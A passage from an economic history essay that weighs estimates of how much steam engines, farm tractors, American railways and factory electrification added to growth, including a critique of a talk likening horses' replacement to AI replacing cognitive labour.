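High-pressure engines used less fuel, and Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, adopted them early in the nineteenth century. They became profitable in textile mills only after engineers developed the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850, and engineers then put much more effort into developing high-pressure engines. The maximum pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

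Steam also had few users. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used practically none. In 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock, and expanding their use meant paying for engines, boilers and the mills to put them in.

The early engines mostly did work that other power sources could already do. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. A mill that switched to steam therefore saved only the difference in cost between the engine and a water wheel. Von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 percent lower.

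### More efficient engines, more coal

In 1865, when steam was making its largest contribution to growth, William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines would increase Britain's total coal consumption. They would make power cheaper, and people would find more uses for it. Many people hoped that efficiency would make the coal last longer, which Jevons called "a confusion of ideas". His best example was the Scottish ironworks, which had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds while their total coal consumption rose tenfold.

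The figures for steam engines fit his prediction. Between about 1850 and 1907, coal use per horsepower-hour fell from 5 pounds to 2, but steam horsepower rose 20-fold. If engines ran for similar hours, they burned about eight times as much coal, while the economy grew a little over threefold. Very little of the growth in steam power came from replacing water wheels, whose total capacity fell by only about 50,000 horsepower after 1870.

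These figures do not show that efficiency was the cause. If coal is half the cost of steam power, an engine that needs 1 percent less coal makes power only 0.5 percent cheaper. Total coal use then rises only if the price elasticity of demand for power is above 2. In general, the elasticity has to exceed 1 divided by coal's share of the cost. Engines also became about 60 percent cheaper between 1850 and 1910, which encouraged people to burn more coal whether or not the engines were efficient.

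Still, demand for steam power seems to have been elastic. Spending on it rose from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1850 to 1.9 percent in 1910, while its price more than halved. Spending on light also rose early in its price collapse.

### Was coal necessary?

Some historians think this kind of accounting misses what mattered most about coal. E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, argued that before coal nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, so the amount of land limited how much an economy could produce. A country could prosper for a century, as the Dutch had done, and then stall. Coal removed that limit. Wrigley estimated that by 1850, replacing Britain's coal with firewood would have taken a woodland larger than England and Wales.

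Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, uses coal to explain the inventions themselves. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned fuel to save labour could pay in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere. Newcomen's engine used so much coal that it was mainly worth running at coal mines, but engineers gradually made such engines efficient enough to be useful where coal was expensive.

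If Wrigley is right, steam's small cost share is as poor a guide to its importance as electricity's is in Baqaee and Farhi's comparison with Walmart. Crafts accepts part of this. He writes that his method measures steam's contribution after the fact and does not answer the "much harder" question of how much faster productivity grew because of steam.

But he also concludes that steam was not the main cause of British growth in the nineteenth century, and the timing supports him. Growth had already picked up by 1830, when steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power. Growth had also sped up less than historians once believed, with total factor productivity rising only about 0.3 percent a year between 1780 and 1831. Gregory Clark and David Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution*, found that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, rather than because mining improved,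 and that it could have expanded before 1760. In their view, having coalfields added very little to British incomes.

The timing is good evidence that steam did not start the Industrial Revolution, but much weaker evidence against Wrigley's argument. People also burned coal to heat homes, smelt iron and fire bricks, and an account of steam power leaves those uses out. A limit on energy from land would also have mattered more as the economy grew. Between 1830 and 1870, water power rose by less than half while steam power rose 13-fold. Nobody knows how much of that expansion Britain could have managed with more water wheels and imported timber. It is quite possible both that cheap steam added only a few tenths of a percentage point to growth in any year and that growth could not have lasted so long without coal.

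### How tractors replaced horses

Steam engines did not make horses redundant. The US farm censuses in USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900, a fivefold rise as the railways expanded. Trains carried goods only between stations, so horses had to haul them at either end, but the spread of farming into the West, which the railways made easier, probably mattered more. In 1910 only about 3.5 million horses lived off farms, compared with 24 million horses and mules on them, so hauling goods to and from stations cannot be the main reason for the rise.

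Steam was a poor substitute for horses in the fields. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded. Horses began to disappear only after manufacturers developed small tractors with internal combustion engines. In the table below, the animal numbers come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), and the estimates of pulling power come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

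| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 million | almost none |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

The number of animals peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. It then fell by about 3 percent a year in the 1920s and 1930s, 6 percent a year in the 1940s and almost 9 percent a year in the 1950s.

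The decline started slowly because early tractors could do only some of the work. They were good at ploughing, which took about 60 percent of the power needed over a year to grow wheat. But they were too heavy and too low to drive between rows of growing corn or cotton, so cultivating those crops was a weak link of the kind described in the first section. A farmer who bought a tractor could sell the extra horse or two he kept for ploughing, but he still had to feed the rest of the team.

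Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. In 1922 International Harvester offered a shaft that let the tractor's engine drive other equipment, and by 1925 it was selling the Farmall, which was light and high enough to cultivate row crops. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Even so, about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor in 1940 still kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms had stopped needing horses by the early 1940s.

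Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. Their real price fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and feed prices fell too because far fewer animals needed feeding. This kept horses competitive for longer, particularly in the South, where horse prices had already halved when no more than about 1 percent of farms in some states had a tractor. Earlier economists were puzzled that studies found so little difference in cost between horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this to the price of horses, which kept adjusting to close the gap.

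Breeders reacted much sooner than you would guess from the total number of horses. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When this ratio fell in the early 1920s, breeding fell too. By the middle of the decade, the number of registered stallions in the main breeding states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier, and horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power. But horses could work for many years, so the existing ones stayed in use, and the average age rose from about 9 in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

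### What the tractor was worth

Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, estimate that the United States would have been 8 percent poorer in 1954 without tractors and the harvesting machines that depended on the same engines. In their counterfactual, farmers give up all this equipment and spend the proceeds on horses and mules, but keep modern seeds and fertiliser.

At the 1910 rate, 100 acres of crops would need about seven animals. Their feed and normal crop failures would take 26 of those acres. To feed the country, farmers would have to harvest 382 million acres instead of 329 million, even after the country gave up nearly all its crop exports apart from cotton. At 1910 levels of labour per acre, that would take 14.4 million full-time workers instead of the 6 million that farms actually employed. The extra 8.4 million would have to leave other jobs, in which they produced about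 $27.8 billion a year. Adding the lost exports and other small items, and subtracting the cost of tractor fuel, brings the total loss to $29.2 billion.

Almost the whole estimate thus depends on the assumption that farm work would have needed as much labour per acre in 1954 as in 1910. Steckel and White defend this assumption by arguing that American farmers had always been short of labour and had already saved as much of it as they could. The assumption seems doubtful over 44 years in which farmers also acquired trucks, electricity and other better equipment.

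Olmstead and Rhode based their estimate on studies of particular farm tasks and got a much smaller number. They conclude that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, equivalent to 1.7 million workers. At the wage that Steckel and White use, those hours would be worth about 1.6 percent of output in 1954. This is a lower bound and excludes the tractor's savings at harvest after 1944, so the true figure for tractors and harvesters together is probably between 2 and 8 percent. Even 8 percent adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth when spread over 44 years.

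The gain was large for a single machine because people who left farming found work in manufacturing and services, an example of the movement of resources described in the first section. Agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from about a third in 1910 to a tenth in 1954.

### The "Horses" argument

In December 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a talk called *Horses* that uses this history as a warning. Engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years, he says, and for the first 120 years horses were unaffected. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Engines had improved steadily but became able to replace horses suddenly. He describes the same pattern in computer chess and in his own job, where Anthropic's model Claude quickly came to answer most of the questions that new colleagues used to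 ask him.

The rate of improvement is about right. Coal use fell from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 2 over some 140 years, an improvement in efficiency of about 21 percent a decade. The figure for horses is wrong, at least for farm horses. In Kilby's table, their number fell 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and it took 42 years, from 1918 to 1960, to fall nearly 90 percent. The talk's description fits horses in towns and mines much better. Their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to Olmstead and Rhode, with most of the fall after 1920.

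Attributing the replacement of horses to steady progress in engines is also misleading. Steam engines became 15 times as efficient and still could not plough most fields. A different kind of engine replaced farm horses, and only after two decades of work on wheels, hitches and ground clearance. Someone tracking coal use per horsepower-hour in 1900 could not have predicted when that would happen. This does not undermine the talk's warning. If anything, it suggests that a smooth trend in one measure of performance gives even less notice of replacement than the talk implies.

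Another problem with comparing horses to human workers is that horses were a small part of the economy. Farm animals ate the crops from about 22 percent of harvested cropland. Those crops were worth roughly $1.1 billion in 1909, or about 3 percent of national output. Jones and Tonetti put the share of cognitive labour at about a third of GDP. We can therefore learn very little from the replacement of horses about how fast output would grow if machines took over cognitive labour, or how an economy would cope with a change of that size.

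Horses also owned nothing, so all the gains from replacing them went to people. Many workers own houses, shares or pensions and would receive some of the income from machine cognition, which they could spend on things that other people make. Workers who have only their labour to sell are more like the horse, although they can vote for taxes and benefits. When horses lost their value, owners stopped breeding them. The number of human workers will not adjust that way, so an equivalent fall in demand for their labour would reduce wages and employment.

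Retraining protects workers only while there are enough jobs left that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The ability to retrain is perhaps the most common objection to comparing workers with horses. American farm workers did retrain on a huge scale, and they are a better precedent than horses for what happens when machines take over one kind of work. But horses also changed jobs when railways took over long-distance transport. They did more local haulage and farm work, and their numbers kept rising for decades, then fell sharply once machines could do all of those jobs more cheaply.

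## Railways: three estimates of what cheap transport was worth

Crafts estimated that railways added more to British growth between 1830 and 1870 than stationary steam engines did. Estimates for American railways differ by a factor of ten. A lecture by the economist Richard Hornbeck, *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (2025), gives three estimates of the GDP the United States would have lost without railways in 1890: 2.7, 3.2 and 27 percent.

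The three estimates use much the same freight rates. Around 1890, moving a ton of goods one mile cost 23.1 cents by wagon, 0.63 cents by train and 0.49 cents by boat. A railway therefore cut the cost per mile about 37-fold for a farmer who had relied on wagons, but a farmer beside a canal or river could already ship by boat for slightly less per mile than by train. How much the railways were worth depends heavily on which kind of farmer was typical.

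### Fogel's social saving

The economic historian Robert Fogel devised the social saving to estimate what cheap transport was worth. Railways carried a sixth as much freight as boats in 1851–52 and five times as much in 1889, and historians had taken this shift as proof that the economy could not have grown without railways. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that a tiny difference in cost could have caused it. If trains saved 2 cents a bushel for a Chicago merchant who made 9 cents on each bushel of wheat, his profit would rise by 22 percent, so he would send all his wheat by rail. Yet 2 cents a bushel on all such wheat came to only $3.3 million a year, in an economy of $12 billion.

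Fogel estimated what it would have cost to use boats and wagons for the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the big Midwestern markets to cities in the East and South in 1890. His published totals cover all four foods, but his rates can also be used to calculate a figure for wheat alone.

About 5 million tons of wheat made the journey. The average ton travelled 1,044 miles, mostly by rail, at 0.434 cents per ton-mile, for a total of $22.7 million. Water routes were longer, at 1,574 miles, but cost only 0.139 cents per ton-mile, so the same wheat would have travelled by water for $11.0 million. The case for the railways rests on costs that the water rates left out, because on freight charges alone they seem to have wasted money.

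| Cost of moving the wheat without railways | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Freight by water | 1,574 miles at 0.139 cents | 11.0 |
| Lost cargo | Insurance at 1% of value | 1.5 |
| Transfers between vessels | Two per ton, at 50 cents each | 5.0 |
| Larger stocks in eastern cities | Interest and storage on half a year's shipments | 6.9 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | A tenth of the wheat, 50 miles at 25 cents | 6.3 |
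| Canals and river works funded by taxes | Wheat's share, by weight, of 6% interest on $293 million | 5.7 |
| Total | | 36.4 |

Cities would have needed the larger stocks because boats were slower and could not run for five months of the year. Subtracting the actual cost of $22.7 million leaves a social saving of $13.7 million, or 0.11 percent of GNP. Fogel estimated the saving for all four foods at $70 million, about 0.6 percent. Even if the railways had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3 percent.

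These numbers are rough. Fogel took his distances from a sample of 30 of 875 routes and used the Chicago–New York wheat rate for all grain. But he tended to overstate the saving. For example, he assumed that boats took a month longer than trains, though the speeds he quotes suggest a difference of less than a week.

The result depends far more on the alternative to the railway. Fogel calculated that the saving would have exceeded a third of GNP if wagons had been the only alternative. But hauling a ton of wheat, worth $30, 900 miles by wagon would have cost $225, so this figure is an extreme case of the overstatement described in the first section. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, shows that the error grows with the size of the price fall. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the real benefit to users is 69 percent of the social saving when the price halves, and 26 percent when it falls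 tenfold. Moving wheat by water would have cost only about 1.6 times as much as by rail, for which the same formula gives 78 percent.

Fogel's 1964 book added shipments within regions, including the haul from the farm, and reached an estimate of 2.7 percent of GDP. He regarded this as an upper limit because, without railways, people free to move production closer to customers would presumably have lost less.

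### What railways did to the value of farmland

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, let people and production move. They worked out the cheapest route between every pair of counties, using any mix of wagon, boat and train, and summarised each county's position in one number:

market access = sum over all other counties of population × (1 + t/P)^(−θ)

Here t is the cost of shipping a ton to the other county, P is the average price of a ton of goods, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as shipping costs rise. The paper sets P at $35 and estimates θ at 8.22. Suppose the other county is 100 miles away and has 10,000 people. Shipping by wagon costs $23.10 a ton, so those people count as about 160. Shipping by rail costs $1.63 a ton, including a 50-cent transfer at each end, so they count as about 6,900.

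Donaldson and Hornbeck then measured how much farmland rose in value where market access improved. Comparing counties with and without a railway would be misleading, because companies built lines where they expected growth. A county's market access also changes when companies build lines hundreds of miles away, and those decisions have much less to do with the county's own prospects.

They estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent. The lost income from that land comes to 3.2 percent of GDP a year. In their model, workers and capital leave badly connected counties until they earn as much as they would elsewhere. Because land is immobile, the whole gain from railways goes into land rents, and so does the whole loss from removing them. The population also falls by 58 percent as workers leave.

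*The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) attributes at least a quarter of the growth in the Midwest's cultivable land during the 1850s to railways, and possibly two-thirds or more. Farmers kept more of the final price of their crops, so they cleared more land.

The closeness of the 3.2 and 2.7 percent estimates is less reassuring than it would be if the studies were more independent. Both start from farming, use the same freight rates, and assume that markets are efficient, so that the last worker hired or ton of material bought adds exactly as much value as it costs.

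### Why the third estimate is so much larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, drop that assumption. Suppose a mill turns 80 cents' worth of labour, materials and capital into a dollar's worth of cloth. In an efficient economy, the mill or its competitors would expand until the 20-cent gap disappeared. If market power or a shortage of credit prevents this, society gains 20 cents whenever the mill makes another dollar's worth of cloth. Cheap transport leads the mill to produce more, and the resulting gain doesn't show up in freight bills or land rents.

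They digitised records from the US Census of Manufactures for 1860, 1870 and 1880, covering 1,802 counties. Manufacturers' recorded costs averaged 80 percent of revenue. Where market access grew by an extra 24 percent, revenue grew by an extra 19 percent, and spending on labour and materials rose at about the same rate. The surplus of revenue over costs, which they call productivity, rose by 20 percent. They found little sign that factories got more output from the same inputs. Instead, the counties had more factories of about the same size, and the gap between revenue and costs stayed about the same as a share of revenue.

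To get from counties to the whole country, they add these gaps to a model like Donaldson and Hornbeck's. Without railways, the model has the US population of 1890 falling by 66 percent, as workers go wherever they can earn the same real wage. Most of the loss then follows from multiplying three numbers:

0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234

The first is the average gap between the value of output and its cost, as a fraction of revenue. The second is the fall in input use, in logarithms, which corresponds to a drop of about two-thirds. The third is total sales divided by GDP, which exceeds 1 because firms sell materials to each other. Their product is equivalent to a loss of about 21 percent. The rest of the 26.7 percent arises because production shifts away from the counties with the widest gaps.

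Only about a fifth of the gain came from railways moving resources to better uses, which is the common explanation. The rest came from using more people, materials and capital in an economy where almost every kind of production was too small. If the population stays at its actual level, the loss drops to 5.5 percent. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent for the direct cost of transport gives about 8 percent.

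The gaps explain nearly all of the difference from the earlier estimates. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, lower land values account for a loss of 3.5 percent of GDP, close to Donaldson and Hornbeck's figure, and the additional 26.7 percent loss would be zero without the gaps. The gaps also invalidate Fogel's upper limit, because he assumed that society loses little by giving up an activity that has become too expensive to continue. If that activity was producing a dollar of value for 87 cents, society loses 13 cents that his method doesn't count. The cost-share rule also omits this loss, because it rests on Hulten's theorem, which assumes efficient markets.

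The railway companies received little of this benefit. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railways returned 48 percent a year to society on the capital invested in them, of which the companies kept 7 percent.

### How far to trust the 27 percent

The estimate assumes that the whole gap between revenue and recorded cost means production was too small, but some of the gap may be cost that the census missed. The study values capital at mortgage interest rates, which leave out the extra return that investors in a risky factory would have wanted. Owners may also have under-reported their own labour. Hornbeck and Rotemberg tested some of these possibilities, and assuming that firms used the right amount of capital lowers the loss to 20.2 percent. But most of the gap is in materials, and if half of the total gap were unrecorded cost, the loss would be roughly half as large. Their 99 percent confidence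 interval, 24.7 to 26.9 percent, reflects only chance variation in the factory data, so it overstates the precision of the estimate.

They also had no comparable data for other sectors and assumed that farms and services had the same gaps as local manufacturers. This is doubtful for farmers, who sold wheat in competitive markets, though many struggled to borrow. If only manufacturing had gaps, the loss would be 16.5 percent.

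The fall in population matters even more. With two-thirds fewer people, the country would have had a far smaller GDP, and the 26.7 percent measures only the lost surplus over the cost of inputs. That loss is also to the United States, not to the world, because immigrants who stayed in Europe would have worked there, probably in industries with gaps of their own. If the population were smaller by a third, roughly the share of immigrants and their children, the loss would be 14 percent. If, in addition, only manufacturing had gaps, the loss would be something like 9 percent.

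There are also reasons to think the number should be larger. The study leaves out passenger travel and any effect of bigger markets on invention. With the population held fixed, real wages in the model also fall by 33 percent as people crowd into places near water. That is hard to reconcile with a total loss of 8 percent, and it suggests that Fogel's figure understates the direct cost of losing the railways.

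The argument that the social saving is not an upper limit seems right, and a loss several times Fogel's is plausible. The 27 percent figure requires both wide gaps throughout the economy and an enormous fall in population. Even so, it does not imply very fast growth. Productivity in 1890 would have been 15.6 percent lower with only the railways that existed in 1860, so thirty years of further building added a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

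The same effect could enlarge the gains from machine cognition. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the gap in American manufacturing was about 0.3 in 1997, wider than in their historical data. But the railways' extra gain came from the economy using more workers and materials. Firms that used AI to produce the same output with fewer people would save on wages but would not create that extra gain.

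### Wagons, terminals and land

Railways made transport cheap only as far as the station, and beyond it goods still went by wagon. At these rates, a 30-mile wagon trip cost $6.93 a ton, as much as 1,100 miles by train, and railway towns needed more horses to haul goods, as the previous section described. In the wheat calculation, carrying a tenth of the crop 50 miles by wagon costs more than half as much as carrying all of it 1,574 miles by water. Canals were a poor substitute for railways, although boats were cheaper per mile, because they would have left too many places dependent on wagons. Adding a network of canals Fogel had proposed would have reduced Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimated loss only from 26.7 to 23.5 percent. They called the railways "cheap at twice the price" because doubling rail rates would have caused a loss of just 8.7 percent.

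Terminals added a charge that did not depend on distance. One 50-cent transfer cost as much as 79 miles of rail transport, so lower rail rates did little to reduce the cost of short trips. Some goods also needed other inventions before they could benefit much from railways. Better market access had little effect on food manufacturing before 1880, and refrigerated railcars came into wide use only in the 1880s.

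Land also limited the gains. A railway could make distant prairie worth farming, but farmers still had to clear it, and the number of unconnected places kept shrinking. Most of the benefit had arrived by 1880, so stopping construction that year would have lowered productivity in 1890 by only 2.6 percent.

Terminals were the main obstacle in ocean shipping until the middle of the twentieth century. Dockworkers loaded most manufactured goods piece by piece, and handling at the ports often cost more than the voyage. In 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent a converted tanker from Newark to Houston with its deck full of truck-sized metal boxes. Cranes could lift these containers directly between ship and truck, which made loading far cheaper, but only at ports with the right cranes and enough storage space. Shipping lines had to build new vessels and agree on standard container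 sizes, and dockworkers' unions had to negotiate contracts that allowed much smaller crews. Many old city docks lost their trade to new ports with more land. Regular container services across the Atlantic began only in 1966, and traffic then grew quickly. Tariffs were falling in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in world trade came from the container.

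## Electric power in factories: a forty-year delay

Like shipping containers, electric motors seem to have brought their full benefit only after their users had rebuilt around them. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network, but *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) puts electricity's share of the horsepower in American factories at less than a tenth in 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) reports that the share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

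Electricity became cheaper much more slowly than light did. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, gives TFP growth in American electric utilities as 5.3 percent a year between 1899 and 1929, which compounds to 4.7-fold. If prices followed costs, electricity became nearly five times cheaper relative to the labour and capital that produced it. By 1929 American manufacturers paid an average of 1.27 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*

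Damron cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a manufacturer's costs. Even at 3 percent, the cost-share rule gives a gain of less than 5 percent from a fivefold fall in price, spread over thirty years. Manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 percent *a year* in the 1920s. If electricity caused much of that growth, it must have done so by changing how factories worked.

### From shafts to wires

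In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. Managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, so materials often went back and forth across the building between stages of production. A repair in one department could stop the whole plant.

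The first electric motors changed little of this. In a system called group drive, a motor turned one section of shafting, which ran a group of machines through the old belts. Many firms added motors to the equipment they had, which saved some fuel but left the building and the flow of work the same.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and a factory could spread out on a single floor. The building cost less because its walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Workers could change or repair one section while the others kept running. Moving materials accounted for over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 survey that Damron cites, so a better layout could save far more than cheaper power. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into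 the same building after it electrified.

A firm usually needed a new factory to get all of this, and most firms already had a factory that worked. Suppose an old steam mill spends 90 cents on wages, fuel and materials for every dollar's worth of cloth. A new electric mill would spend 80 cents, plus 15 cents in interest and depreciation on the new building and machines. The owner has already paid for the old mill and will keep running it, because 90 cents is less than 95. Switching becomes worthwhile only when the old mill wears out or the total cost of the electric mill falls below 90 cents.

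David and Wright think this was the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Several things then changed at once. The real price of power from regional utilities had fallen substantially after 1914–17, and firms were investing heavily in new plant. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Firms therefore had more reason to save labour, and they looked for workers with enough schooling to keep learning new routines.

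### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. Growth then sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions. Factories also needed less capital per unit of output in 15 of 17 groups, which is consistent with lighter buildings and fewer stoppages contributing to the change.

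David and Wright compared industries in a companion paper to estimate how much electricity contributed to the acceleration. TFP growth had accelerated most where unit drive spread fastest, and the relationship implies that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, half of the acceleration. But firms that bought new motors in the 1920s often bought new buildings and other new machines too, and it is hard to separate their effects by comparing industries.

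Crafts used this estimate to compare electricity with steam and with information and communications technology (ICT), which covers computers, software and communications equipment. His growth accounting was the same kind as for steam, but for electricity he also counted spillovers.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth | Share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
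| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| ICT, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| ICT, US | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| ICT, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Crafts concluded that computers had done at least as well as electricity at a similar stage, and that economists had expected too much of them too soon. Part of the difference is due to measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for electric motors. Without that adjustment, the figures for ICT before 1995 would be almost 0.2 points lower and close to electricity's.

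The electricity figure for the 1920s is the least secure in the table. About 0.7 of its 0.98 points comes from multiplying David and Wright's 2.4 points by manufacturing's share of GDP, roughly 30 percent. Without that 0.7, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year. Crafts also assumed no spillovers before 1919 or outside manufacturing, so he may have missed gains in offices and shops.

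Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated the sources of American economic growth using better measures of workers' education. They still find that manufacturing produced roughly three-quarters of the country's total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the 1920s. But they reject the claim that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, and they give more credit to how readily better firms could displace worse ones.

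### Evidence from cotton mills

Damron used state records to follow 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina. The share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Compared with mills that did not switch, those that did raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. They installed more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain, and they did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron infers that most of the gain came from reorganising the work.

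A comparison of mills supports this. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, which could easily be chance. The all-electric mills may also have had better managers, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

These gains are too small to have produced the surge of the 1920s on their own. Electricity's share of factory power rose by about 30 percentage points that decade. If every switch raised TFP by 9 percent, manufacturing TFP would have risen by about 2.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.3 points a year, far below David and Wright's figure of 2.4. Damron finds that in other industries, output per worker rose by about 25 percent in established plants that electrified. Even if all of that were TFP, the same calculation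 would give only about 0.7 points a year. The rest must have come from new factories, from plants that already had electricity and moved on to unit drive, or from something else, such as assembly lines and the response to higher wages.

### Was electricity simply too expensive?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue in *Powering Up Productivity* that the delay had a simpler cause. Early utilities could not send power far at a reasonable cost, so cheap electricity was available mainly near hydroelectric plants. Factories that could get it benefited quickly.

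Within each county, the study compares productivity growth after 1890 in industries that used a lot of power, such as iron and steel, with growth in industries that used little. It then tests whether the difference was larger in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Other causes of fast growth in a county would distort the result only if they favoured power-intensive industries in particular.

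In counties near hydropower, an industry at the 75th percentile of power use had gained about 4 percent on one at the 25th percentile by 1900, and about 11 percent by 1920. These counties and others had shown no such difference in 1880. Industries near hydropower that used a lot of power also began using more capital per worker and fewer craftsmen within about ten years of electricity arriving. When Fiszbein and colleagues compare industries across the whole country instead, they find no clear benefit until 1930. On this reading, the national delay was mostly the time cheap power took to reach everyone.

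This is better evidence on timing than a national series can provide, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The estimates for 1920 imply that 1 percent more electric horsepower per unit of output raises output per worker by 1.5 percent. At that rate, doubling electric horsepower per unit of output would nearly triple output per worker. Either proximity to hydropower brought these industries other advantages, or the data on electricity use are too noisy to support the calculation. The 4 percent gain by 1900 is also surprising, because the average industry then had only about 0.07 electric horsepower per worker.

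International evidence is mixed. Ristuccia and Solomou looked for a lasting rise in manufacturing productivity growth in five countries as electricity spread. They found a lasting rise in the United States, Britain and Japan, a temporary rise in France, and no rise in Germany that they could distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, growth in electricity use per worker had a correlation of only 0.22 with growth in output per worker. This is strong evidence against the view that electrification raises productivity everywhere, but weaker evidence against David's account, because five years in a depression may be too short for factories to reorganise.

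British manufacturers paid about 50 percent more for electricity in 1935 than American ones, which fits the argument about price. The timing of British growth fits too, since engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing TFP grew faster after 1929 than in the late 1920s. But by then British firms could copy American factories, so they may have had less to work out for themselves.

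To separate the two explanations, a historian would need the local price of power and, for each factory, its annual output and the dates when it installed its first motors and changed its layout. If price was the obstacle, productivity should rise soon after cheap power arrives, in old and new factories alike. If reorganisation was the obstacle, old factories with cheap power should lag behind new ones nearby, and productivity should rise when the layout changes rather than when the motors arrive. Fiszbein and colleagues rely on censuses ten years apart, so they cannot distinguish a gain that took one year from one that took eight.

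Damron's mills provide part of this test and show both obstacles. Factories outside textiles were more likely to use electricity if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Of the 136 cotton mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Of those 19, five were in towns with no electrified mill and three had moved into existing factories. Established mills were slower to adopt electricity than new ones, especially if they had water power, which cost little to run. It seems likely that the price and reach of the electricity supply determined when a factory could electrify, while the factory's age and layout determined how much it gained. These factors also interact, because cheaper power makes it worth scrapping an old mill sooner.

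### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort productivity statistics. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 rolls of cloth a year. For two years, five of them redesign the layout, and output falls to 95 rolls a year. In the third year the five return to making cloth, and the new layout lets the 100 workers make 110 rolls. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent and then rises by 16 percent.

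The redesign was an investment, though, and the statistics leave it out. Counted at cost, it was worth five rolls a year, so productivity did not fall at all in the first two years. After that the factory owns an asset worth ten rolls. If investors require a return of 10 percent, one roll a year is the return on that asset, and the true gain in productivity is about 9 percent. In general,

measured growth ≈ true growth − i × (growth of hidden investment − growth of measured output) + k × growth of hidden capital

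where i is hidden investment as a share of total output and k is the share of income that hidden capital earns. Early on, firms invest heavily but have built up little hidden capital, so measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the capital keeps growing, and measured growth is too high.

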